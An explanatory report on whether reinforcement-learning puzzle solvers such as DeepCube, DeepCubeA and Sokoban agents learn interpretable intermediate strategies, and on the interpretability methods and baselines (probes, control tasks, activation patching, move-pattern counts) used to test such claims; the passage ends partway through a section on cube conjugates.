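# Whether Puzzle Solvers Trained by Reinforcement Learning Discover Interpretable Intermediate Strategies

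## What it means to find a strategy without being taught

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward from its surroundings. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Puzzles suit this method because a computer can check a solution instantly, but they are also difficult to learn this way because almost every random attempt fails, and a failed attempt provides very little information.

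McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, trained a neural network on the cube with a reward that only distinguished the solved position from all others. They reported that the finished solver, DeepCube, often completed a 2×2×2 block at one corner about halfway through a solution, and they likened its approach to that of expert human solvers. Training may have produced something like the rule "first build a corner block", or good solutions may tend to look that way to anyone who already knows the human methods. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn on a much smaller puzzle.

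### A puzzle with six positions

A simple puzzle starts with the letters A, B and C in a row, in any order. There are two moves: L swaps the first two letters and R swaps the last two. The goal is ABC. Each of the six arrangements is a *state*, or position. The reward might be 1 for reaching ABC and 0 otherwise, or it might also subtract a fixed amount for each move, so that shorter solutions score better. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next move in any position, and a *cost-to-go function* gives the number of moves between a position and the goal. For this puzzle, both fit in a small table.

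| Arrangement | Moves to go | Best next move |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | none |
| BAC | 1 | L |
| ACB | 1 | R |
| BCA | 2 | R |
| CAB | 2 | L |
| CBA | 3 | L or R |

A program can work out the middle column without any examples. It starts with 0 everywhere. Then it goes through the arrangements again and again, leaves ABC at 0, and replaces every other entry by

$$J(s) \leftarrow 1 + \min\big(J(s \text{ after } L),\; J(s \text{ after } R)\big),$$

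using the numbers from the previous pass. After one pass the other five entries all read 1. After two, BCA, CAB and CBA read 2. After three, CBA reads 3 and nothing changes any more. Information about the goal has spread outwards by one move per pass. The cube has far too many positions for a table, so a neural network takes the table's place: it learns from a sample of positions and produces estimates for the rest. Many papers use a *value function* instead, which runs the other way and is higher nearer the goal.

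*Search* means trying out sequences of moves in a simulator before committing to one. From CBA, a program could list every sequence of up to three moves and find that LRL and RLR both end at ABC. Search is unnecessary with a perfect table, but a network's estimates contain errors, and search can catch some of them. A *model-free agent* has no simulator and is not built to learn one, so it has to make a move to find out where the move leads.

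### The puzzles, and how people solve one of them

Rubik's Cube has six faces, and the usual set-up allows twelve moves, a quarter turn of each face in either direction. The letters F, B, L, R, U and D stand for clockwise turns of the front, back, left, right, up and down faces; an apostrophe marks the counter-clockwise turn, so R' undoes R. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, and none is more than 26 quarter turns from the single goal position.

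In the sliding-tile puzzle, numbered tiles sit in a square frame with one gap. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. The familiar fifteen-tile version has about 10¹³ reachable positions.

Sokoban is a puzzle set in a warehouse seen from above. The player walks one square at a time and pushes boxes onto marked targets, one box at a time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost, even though the player can keep moving. On the cube or the sliding tiles, any mistake can be undone with more moves. Researchers interested in planning like Sokoban because an agent that looks no further than its next push will sooner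 or later make a level unsolvable.

The obvious model for an intermediate strategy is the layer-by-layer method for the Rubik's Cube, which most people learn first. The mathematician David Singmaster published a version in 1980. The solver makes a cross of edge pieces on one face, fits the four corners between them to finish a layer, and then fills in the edges of the middle layer. In a common version, the solver then flips the last layer's edges, moves them into place, moves the corners into place, and rotates the corners. Each stage has a name, and an observer can see when it is complete.

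Moving the remaining pieces without ruining the finished ones is difficult, so people memorise short sequences for it. One such sequence, F R U R' U' F', flips edges in the last layer. It turns the front face, makes four other moves, and turns the front face back. A sequence of this form, written aba⁻¹, is a *conjugate*. The first move breaks up part of the finished work and the last move restores it, so the number of correct stickers does not rise steadily during the solve.

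The method is easy to remember but takes many moves. In 1979, Singmaster's own procedure could take as many as 277. A training procedure that penalizes every move therefore provides no incentive to use the method.

### The help that remains

"Without human knowledge" can mean several things. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, as starting from a blank slate, with no knowledge of its domain except the rules. Marcus (2018) disputes this description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. In Marcus's account, what any system can do depends on its built-in algorithms, its built-in formats for representing the world, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in formats or knowledge and almost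 no built-in algorithms. AlphaZero's programmers gave it a tree search, board encodings and a carefully chosen network design.

Marcus's list of the help built into AlphaZero is correct, and it is consistent with the claim that AlphaZero learned without human games. For this report, it is more useful to ask whether a particular piece of help could by itself produce the structure later reported as the network's discovery.

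The encoding of positions can sometimes give a solver part of a strategy. A cube has 54 stickers, and a beginner has to notice that the three stickers on a corner piece always move together. DeepCube's network did not have to learn this, because its input listed the 20 movable pieces and which of 24 possible placements each one occupied. A single entry in that input shows whether a corner piece is in its solved position, so finding the same fact inside the network would not count as a discovery.

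A perfect simulator also makes it harder to tell what a network has learned. DeepCube and AlphaZero both used the exact rules of their games to search, and AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. Such a system's moves depend on both its network and its search, so a regularity in its solutions may come as much from the search as from anything the network learned in training. Model-free agents avoid this problem, which is one reason the work on Sokoban is so important.

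The choice of starting positions can also help a solver learn. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the cube. It made no progress because it never reached the goal and so never received a positive reward. McAleer and colleagues avoided this problem by scrambling a solved cube and training on the positions along the way, with more weight on those closer to the solution. Some training positions were then always within a move of the reward. This helps a great deal and amounts to a course of lessons graded from easy to hard, but the grading is by number of scrambling moves and gives no hint about layers or blocks.

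Plain trial and error is much less likely to succeed when the goal is many moves away. In *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a small network trained with a basic reinforcement learning method solved 75% of test positions one to four moves from the goal and none of those eight or more moves away.

Rewards can reveal more about a strategy to the solver than any other item on the list. A fixed penalty per move favours short solutions but no particular way of reaching them, whereas a reward for progress can favour a particular method. CubeBench, which tests language models on the cube, offers three progress rewards as optional feedback. They are based on the number of correct stickers, the number of finished faces, and an estimate of the remaining distance taken from a common solving method. If a network trained on the finished-faces reward learned to complete faces,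 that would show only that the training worked.

Sokoban researchers use partial credit. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only for finishing would hardly ever receive a reward. It therefore gives a reward of 10 for finishing, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and −0.1 for every step. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the type of network that Bush and colleagues later examined, keeps these rewards but reduces the step penalty to 0.01. Strictly speaking, the best-known Sokoban results therefore do not come from outcome-only training, in which reward depends only on reaching the goal, perhaps with a fixed penalty per move.

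The partial credit gives away less than one might fear. A box that goes onto a target, off it and on again earns 1 − 1 + 1. Over a whole level, the box payments add up to the number of boxes on targets at the end minus the number at the start. If all four boxes start off target, every complete solution in *n* steps earns

$$4 + 10 - 0.01n,$$

whichever box went first and whatever route it took. (Training procedures usually discount later rewards, which tilts the sum a little towards early placements.) Getting a box onto a target is a rewarded event, so nobody should count that as a discovery. The order of the boxes and the routes around the walls are left for the network to find. A stricter reward is workable on very small levels: in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that reads the grid as text receives 1 if every box is on its goal and 0 otherwise, but each level has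 one box and a limit of eight steps.

The network's architecture, the fixed pattern of connections whose strengths training adjusts, also affects what it can easily learn. Many game-playing networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every square of the board. Silver and colleagues note that this suits Go well, because a local pattern means much the same thing wherever it occurs, and suits chess less well. The Sokoban network has a grid of memory cells that lines up with the squares of the warehouse, which is partly why Bush and colleagues looked for information stored square by square. Designers can also build in a subgoal mechanism. The hierarchical solvers that Zawalski and colleagues compare contain a component that learns to propose intermediate positions by imitating about 500,000 example solutions per puzzle. Such solvers show that subgoals are useful, but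 not whether a network would come to use them on its own.

Language models start with the most human knowledge of any solver. Before reinforcement learning, they are trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of which explains how to solve puzzles. If a model's output includes a plan to finish the first layer, that plan may repeat advice from its training text.

### Five claims of different strength

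Reports of learned strategies tend to conflate several claims. The weakest is that a move pattern recurs, which anyone can check by counting. Recurrence may mean little, as the letter puzzle shows. The two shortest solutions of CBA are LRL and RLR, and because each swap undoes itself, both have the conjugate form aba⁻¹. A program that only read moves off the table would therefore produce a conjugate every time it solved CBA. The count is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as how often the same pattern appears in optimal or random solutions.

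A stronger claim is that solutions pass through milestones, positions that a person would recognise as partly solved. Pattern counts cannot support this claim, since the same few moves can occur early or late and with any amount of the puzzle in order. Milestones also need a baseline. Every shortest solution of CBA goes through BAC or ACB, each of which has one end letter already in place. "Place an end letter, then swap the other two" correctly describes the path, but the solver may be just a list of six numbers. Similarly, a quarter turn of the cube disturbs only one layer, so a cube one turn from solved always contains four finished corner blocks, whatever is solving it. A corner block is evidence of strategy only if it appears earlier or more often than the puzzle itself forces it to.

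The next claim is that the network represents a concept, such as "this corner block is complete". Evidence for this has to come from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a position. Milestones in the solutions are not enough, because the six-number table's solutions also pass through them, and the table has no entry for "C is in place". Researchers therefore train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the property off the activations. Even when a probe succeeds, the property may not affect any move, or the encoding may have supplied it from the start, so researchers also change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

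Bush and colleagues require three things of an agent that plans: it forms sequences of possible future actions, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence what it does. A network can represent a concept such as "this box is stuck" without planning. Skilful play doesn't establish planning either, because, as Bush and colleagues note, behaviour that looks like planning might come from complex learned heuristics, a large stock of rules of thumb that together cover most situations. Even a representation of future moves could be a by-product of fixed habits, which make an agent's future moves easy to predict, including from its own activations. The definition therefore includes evaluation, and evidence for it would be the network replacing a bad route with a better one before it moves.

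The last claim is that the network's weights, the numbers set by training, implement an algorithm that a person can write down. Evidence of a plan does not establish this. Researchers may know that a route for each box appears in the activations, and that changing the route changes the pushes, without knowing whether the network extends routes forward from the boxes, traces them back from the targets, or recalls them from similar levels. To find out, they have to follow the computation through the weights and predict what the network will do in new positions, including its mistakes.

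Each of these claims is harder to establish than the one before, but the last does not imply the others. The table for the letter puzzle, together with the instruction "go to the neighbour with the lowest number", is an algorithm that can be fully described. It solves every arrangement in the fewest possible moves, yet it uses no concept of a letter being in place and no plan.

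## How researchers detect a strategy in behaviour and inside a network

A researcher who suspects that a network has learned a strategy can count how often the strategy appears in its solutions, change the puzzle and see how the network responds, read the network's activations, or alter the network itself. These methods range from counting, which takes the least work and supports the weakest conclusions, to altering the network, which takes the most work and supports the strongest. Even then, a careless comparison can lead the researcher to infer a strategy that the network hasn't learned.

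### Counting patterns against a baseline

Researchers should write down a definition of the pattern they want to count before anyone looks at the solutions. Any few hundred solves will include some that look methodical, and if a researcher picks those out by eye, readers of the paper cannot tell how many untidy ones the researcher passed over. Examples picked this way can suggest a pattern to count, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

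The baseline is harder to get right than the definition. On the cube, a conjugate is a sequence of the form aba⁻¹, where a and b turn neighbouring faces. (If they turn the same face or opposite faces, a⁻¹ cancels a and only b remains.) When three moves are drawn at random from the twelve, the second turns a face neighbouring the first with probability 8/12, and the third undoes the first with probability 1/12, so conjugates make up 8/144 of random triples, or 5.6%. If the random generator never undoes its last move, the figure becomes 8/121, or 6.6%.

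A network's solutions could easily exceed both figures without the network having learned anything worth calling a strategy, because efficient solutions are not random. It is more informative to compare them with optimal solutions to the same scrambles. If those contain just as many conjugates, the pattern comes from the cube itself, and any good solver would show it. For a solver that also searches, it helps to run the same search with a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal. A pattern that still appears probably comes from the search.

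A pattern that occurs more often than in any of these baselines is a real feature of that solver's behaviour, but the count doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to it.

### Changing the puzzle

Behavioural tests put the solver in a situation where rival explanations predict different behaviour. One such test applies to networks that run several rounds of internal computation for each move. The experimenter holds the agent still at the start of a level, which gives it extra rounds before it moves, and checks whether it then solves more levels. Bush and colleagues held their Sokoban agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds. The extra rounds should help an agent that refines a plan, but not one that reacts to the board with fixed habits. However, they would also help any other computation that takes a while to settle, including one that only works out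 which squares are dead ends, so an improvement shows that the extra computation is useful but not what it computes.

Altered puzzles can be more specific, and they have overturned some popular explanations. For several years, researchers often explained game-playing networks with saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the network's preferences among moves change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

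Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments on two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball get in behind it. Saliency maps highlighted the gap, but how strongly depended heavily on its location. When the experimenters slid the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. If agents learn to aim at tunnels, as a well-known account holds, the gap should be salient wherever it is. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse, but the maps stayed much as they were in normal play, so they could not be used to predict which changes would affect the agent.

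Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because they considered them subjective, and used probes and interventions instead.

It is hard to infer an agent's internal process from its behaviour, even with a well-designed test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents with a built-in component for predicting the results of their actions, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. If good performance doesn't guarantee accurate look-ahead even in agents designed for it, it is weak evidence of look-ahead in other agents.

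### Reading activations with probes

While a probe learns to read a property off the activations, the network itself stays frozen. In Sokoban, the property might be the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square, with five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. A linear probe computes a score for each label *k*,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights, one per activation, that the probe learns from labelled examples. The label with the highest score is the prediction. If *g* = (2, −1), *w* for "up" is (1, 0) and *w* for "never" is (0.5, −2), then "up" scores 2 and "never" scores 1 + 2 = 3, so of these two the probe picks "never". The network that Bush and colleagues studied has 32 activations per square in each layer, so a probe with five labels needs only 160 weights. Researchers like small linear probes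 because they can do very little of the work themselves.

A probe's score needs a baseline, because some labels are easy to work out from the board alone. For example, nobody will ever push a box off a wall square, so a probe could get the labels for wall squares right even if the network only passed its input along. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the raw board. The gap between the two scores gives an idea of what the network's own processing has added.

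The raw-input comparison can still overstate what the network has learned. Activations at one square include information from the surrounding squares, which a probe on one square of the raw board does not receive. A network of the same design with random weights is a stricter baseline, because it mixes information in the same way but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this check. Its title refers to a 2009 study that found "significant" brain activity in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

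The results of the check can be sobering. The paper probed BERT, a language network, for whether a film review was positive. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of the network with random weights. The calculation is simple. If *B* random networks are probed and *m* of them score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

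$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network.

The choice of score matters as well. In most Sokoban levels, the player never pushes a box off most of the squares. Suppose that of 1,000 squares, 900 carry the label "never" and each of the four directions has 25. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "never" is right 90% of the time. The F1 score exposes it. For a single label,

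$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP* counts the squares that correctly received the label, *FP* those that received it wrongly, and *FN* those that should have received it and did not. For "never", *TP* = 900, *FP* = 100 and *FN* = 0, so F1 = 1800/1900 ≈ 0.947. For each direction *TP* = 0, so F1 = 0. Macro F1 is the plain average over labels:

$$\frac{0.947 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} \approx 0.19.$$

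The 25 "up" squares now count as much as the 900 "never" squares, so a probe can score well only if it gets the rare labels right.

A probe with many parameters might also memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an earlier language network, for the part of speech of each word. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags have no grammatical content, so a high score on them suggests that the probe is memorising. They called the difference between the part-of-speech score and the control score *selectivity*.

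| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the small neural network predicts nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Control tasks are flawed because they assume that only the probe could have learned the random labels. The activations usually encode which word is present, and a probe can use that to predict the labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the least trustworthy method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

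Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's states as it works through a problem, and uses control labels that depend only on how far through the problem each state occurs. A probe for "first layer complete" on the cube would need the same control, since positions late in a solution are more likely to have a complete layer. Other researchers replaced selectivity with measures of how simple a probe can be and still succeed. In the Sokoban network, direct readings of single channels later beat trained probes. A network may also contain information it never uses. No control task addresses this problem, and it led to a bigger change in methods.

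### Changing the network

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count shapes on a grid. They then showed it one image with two objects, A and B, and the same image with B removed. The network processes each image in patches, layer by layer. Huang and Chang copied the activations of a patch from one run into the other and let the computation continue, a method called *activation patching*. If the answer changes, the copied activations must carry information that the network uses.

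When researchers copied the middle-layer activations for object A from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both images. Probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer. Researchers relying on probes alone would therefore have identified the wrong layers as important.

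Another kind of intervention removes information. If a probe reads a property along a direction *w*, the experimenter subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Removing the part of *g* = (3, 4) that lies along *w* = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the network then plays worse, it probably needed the removed information. Deleting anything may do some damage, so a proper control removes the same number of random directions, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes in its review of these methods.

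A network that plays just as well after the removal may still have been using the removed information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. Let an input *X* be 0 or 1, let two internal units *A* and *B* each copy it, and let the output be 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit permanently to 0 has no effect, because the other still copies the input. An experimenter who only sets one unit at a time to 0 would therefore miss that both units affect the output. Setting either unit to 1 when *X* = 0 shows the effect, because the output changes to 1.

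For that reason, the more convincing experiments write information in and predict what the network will do next. Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the activations at a chosen square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

to make the network represent label *k* there, and checked whether the agent took the route this implied. Their baseline was a random vector of similar length. If random vectors had worked as well, the result would have shown only that the agent is easy to disturb.

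A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret, since the probe may have found a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out why this happens with probes that predict a number. Along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activations in that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of the activations, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with covariance 1 and variance 4 gets only 0.25. The probe points mostly along a direction where the network's activations barely move. With λ/*n* = 1, the weights become about 0.001 and 0.2.

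Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. In the activations for one person's name, they replaced the value along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. A probe with a well-chosen penalty fitted less closely but cut the error to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to change the output cut it to 6.4. The probe that predicts a concept most accurately can therefore be nearly useless for testing whether the network uses that concept.

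Part of what a probe reads may have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into features and deletes them in groups. Deleting features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more often.

Interventions on weights follow the same logic. A researcher who thinks that certain connections extend a route by one square can set them to zero, an operation called *ablation*, and predict which levels the agent will now fail. This tests a claim about the algorithm itself, provided the prediction is more specific than "it will get worse". A cruder version removes a whole component and retrains the network from scratch. That shows whether the component helps with learning, but it is weaker evidence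 about how the original network works, because the retrained one may have found a different solution.

### An agent studied like an animal

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, combined several of these methods on one task. They argued that researchers pay too much attention to reward curves and should study artificial agents as biologists study animals. Their task, ForageWorld, is a survival game with no final goal, which makes it quite unlike a puzzle, but they asked a similar question about whether a model-free agent learns to plan.

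The agent lives in a 96×96 grid and sees only a 9×11 window around itself. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, so it has to move on and come back later. The reward is 0.5 per step while health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and drops by 0.2 for each one that falls below half. The agent's network has a memory of 512 units that it updates at every step.

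In a new arena, trained agents first travelled in widening loops around the starting point, then began returning directly to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 of these choices by five agents. The agents favoured places they had visited recently and places where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid places where they had met predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Linear probes on an agent's memory could also decode its position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

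Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe all this as planning-like behaviour that emerged without an explicit model of the world. The behavioural claim is well supported, but the evidence from inside the network is weaker because the agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. When agents were trained without this extra task, the probes did no better than chance, so the map in the original agents' memory was a result of the task. The agents trained without it moved around in much the same way, although they earned less in large arenas, so this behaviour did not depend on the representation that the probes had found.

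Being able to read an agent's future positions from its network doesn't establish planning either, because none of these experiments shows an agent comparing two routes and rejecting one. The ablations all involved training new agents, so they don't test whether an already trained agent uses its stored position to choose where to go.

The study trained five agents per condition, which makes it stronger than most in one respect. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same procedure can end with different solutions. Thousands of test episodes from one agent show precisely how that agent behaves but almost nothing about what the next run would produce. If a strategy appears in all five runs, the share of all runs that would learn it could still plausibly be as low as 55%, since at that share five runs out of five would learn it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With a single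 run, the same reasoning only rules out shares below 5%. For this reason, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report whether their findings hold across random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

It also matters whether the seeds vary the probe or the agent. Bush and colleagues trained each of their Sokoban probes from five seeds on the same agent, so the spread between seeds measures the reliability of the probe. To find out whether planning was specific to that agent, they had to examine others, including one with a different type of network.

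## Repeated move patterns in learned Rubik's Cube solutions

The best-known count of a move pattern in a self-taught puzzle solver comes from work on two Rubik's Cube programs, DeepCube (McAleer and colleagues, 2018) and its successor, DeepCubeA. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepCubeA, which finds much shorter solutions. Both papers report that conjugates, sequences of the form aba⁻¹, are unusually common in the solutions, and both link this to the cube's mathematical structure.

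### Learning outwards from the solved cube

DeepCubeA's training positions all start from a solved cube. The program picks a number between 1 and 30, makes that many random moves, and takes the result as a training position *s*. It then tries each of the twelve possible moves from *s*, runs the network on the twelve positions they lead to, and computes a new target for *s*:

$$J'(s) = \min_a \big(1 + J(s \text{ after } a)\big).$$

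This is the same update that filled in the table for the three-letter puzzle, but applied to a network. Suppose a cube is two moves from solved and the network's estimates for its twelve neighbours run from 1.2 to 3.5. The target is then 2.2, and training moves the network's estimate for the cube towards it. As in the table, accurate values spread outwards from the goal, which always counts as 0. Agostinelli and colleagues saw this during training, when the network could solve lightly scrambled cubes long before heavily scrambled ones.

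When a network produces its own training targets, its errors can feed back into its training. DeepCubeA therefore uses two copies of the network, one that learns and a frozen one that supplies the targets. The program replaces the frozen copy only after the learning copy's error falls below a threshold. When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced it at every step instead, training sometimes became unstable. The full training run took 36 hours and used 10 billion examples.

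DeepCube learned in much the same way, but its network had two outputs, a value for the position and a probability for each move. The reward was 1 for reaching the solved cube and −1 for every other move. The value's target was the highest sum of reward and estimated value among the twelve next positions, and the probabilities' target was the move that gave that sum. DeepCube's input listed the pieces and their placements, whereas DeepCubeA's gave only the colour at each of the 54 sticker locations, so DeepCubeA's network had to learn which stickers move together.

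### The search behind every solution

Neither program simply plays the move that its network prefers. DeepCube uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the scrambled cube. On each pass it walks down the tree, choosing at every position the move with the highest score,

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where *Q* is the best value found so far beyond that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* counts how often the search has already tried it, and *c* is a constant. (The full formula has another term, which keeps parallel searches apart.) The second part shrinks as the search repeats a move, so the search gradually turns to alternatives. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it adds the twelve positions that can follow and passes the network's value for the edge position back up the path.

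Once the solved cube appears in the tree, a separate program searches the whole tree for the shortest route to it. This step cut the median solution by three moves, mostly by removing loops. McAleer and colleagues therefore counted patterns in sequences that had already been processed by a program that involved no learning. DeepCube solved all 640 of its test cubes, with a median of 30 moves and about ten minutes per cube.

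DeepCubeA uses weighted A* search instead. It keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly explores those with the lowest

$$f = \lambda g + h,$$

where *g* is the number of moves made so far and *h* is the network's estimate of the moves remaining. With λ = 1, a position 10 moves in with an estimated 12 to go scores 22, and one 6 moves in with 15 to go scores 21, so the second comes first. DeepCubeA sets λ to 0.6. The scores become 18 and 18.6, and the first position wins. A low λ favours positions that look close to the goal, even if the route to them was long. This saves time at the price of some detours.

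DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test cubes, generating an average of 6.6 million positions per cube. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, a solution two moves longer for 36.4%, and one four moves longer for 3.3%. A pattern in these solutions could come from the network, the search, or the cube itself.

### Counting triplets

McAleer and colleagues counted every triplet of consecutive moves in DeepCube's 640 solutions. The 14 most common triplets were all conjugates, and conjugates as a group were more frequent than other triplets.

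This result is striking because only about one in 14 of the 1,728 possible triplets is a conjugate. But the comparison group is weak because it includes 288 triplets with wasted moves, such as F F' R. The final shortest-path step is meant to remove these moves, so including these triplets lowers the average for non-conjugates. McAleer and colleagues also had no count from a different solver, so they could not tell whether good solutions contain many conjugates regardless of which solver finds them.

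Agostinelli and colleagues made that comparison in their 2019 paper, counting triplets in DeepCubeA's solutions and in those of a hand-built program that always finds a shortest solution. That program uses group theory and 182 gigabytes of lookup tables, known as pattern databases, which store the exact number of moves needed to solve parts of the cube. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last two are baselines that anyone can calculate.

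| Pattern | Example | DeepCubeA | Optimal solver | Random moves | Random unshortenable triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba⁻¹ | F R F' | 13.11% | 9.15% | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| aba | F R F | 8.86% | 9.63% | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| aab | F F R | 4.96% | 5.30% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| abb | F R R | 4.92% | 5.35% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The random-moves column assumes that all twelve moves are equally likely at each step. The second move then turns a different face with probability 10/12, and the third undoes the first with probability 1/12, which gives 10/144, or 6.9%. (The earlier figure of 5.6% left out pairs of opposite faces, such as F B F'.) The other three patterns have the same rate. DeepCubeA's 13.11% is nearly twice this rate, and the paper describes it as significantly above random, but the optimal solver's 9.15% is also above 6.9%.

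The last column explains why. An optimal solution never contains three moves that one or two moves could replace. Three quarter turns that cannot be shortened lead to 1,068 different positions. Twelve of these need only turns of a single face or a pair of opposite faces, 288 need one switch to a different axis, and 768 need two. Conjugates account for 96 of them, since there are twelve choices for a and eight for b, and 96/1,068 is 9.0%. The pattern aba also reaches 96 positions, but aab and abb reach only 48 each, because F F and F' F' are the same half turn. (Another dozen positions, such as the one after F F B, fit different patterns depending on the order of the moves.)

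The optimal solver's figures are all close to this column, so its solutions contain about as many conjugates as one would expect from the absence of wasted moves alone. This baseline depends on counting F F R and F' F' R as one triplet. Counting them separately would lower the conjugates' share to 6.8%, but it would also make aab and abb more common than conjugates, which they are not in the optimal solutions.

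Conjugates make up about four percentage points more of DeepCubeA's triplets than of the optimal solver's. Each solver's solutions contain some 19,000 triplets, so chance differences between test cubes cannot explain the gap. In practice the difference is modest, at roughly one conjugate per solve. A solution of 21.5 moves has 19.5 triplets, so DeepCubeA makes about 2.6 conjugates per cube, compared with 1.7 for the optimal solver. The other three patterns are all slightly rarer in DeepCubeA's solutions than in the optimal ones, so the excess is specific to conjugates.

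The extra conjugates could reflect a general tendency of the network, or they could be a by-product of unnecessary moves in its longer solutions. If DeepCubeA's 603 optimal solutions contain conjugates at the optimal solver's rate, its 397 longer solutions must contain them at about twice that rate, around 18%. Counting conjugates separately in the two groups would show which explanation is correct.

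Researchers could test whether the pattern comes from the search by keeping the search and changing the network. Agostinelli and colleagues ran their search with a pattern database in place of the network and got longer solutions, but they compared solution lengths and running times, not move patterns. *ConPoLe*, a solver from *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains* (2021), would allow a second comparison because it combines a differently trained network with the same search. Its solutions average 39.4 moves, compared with 21.6 for DeepCubeA.

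### What a conjugate does to the pieces

Both papers explain the pattern by stating that conjugates are necessary for manipulating specific pieces without affecting the positions of others, but the mathematics supports only part of this claim. If it were right, frequent conjugates would suggest that the solver had learned to protect the pieces it had already solved, as a person does.

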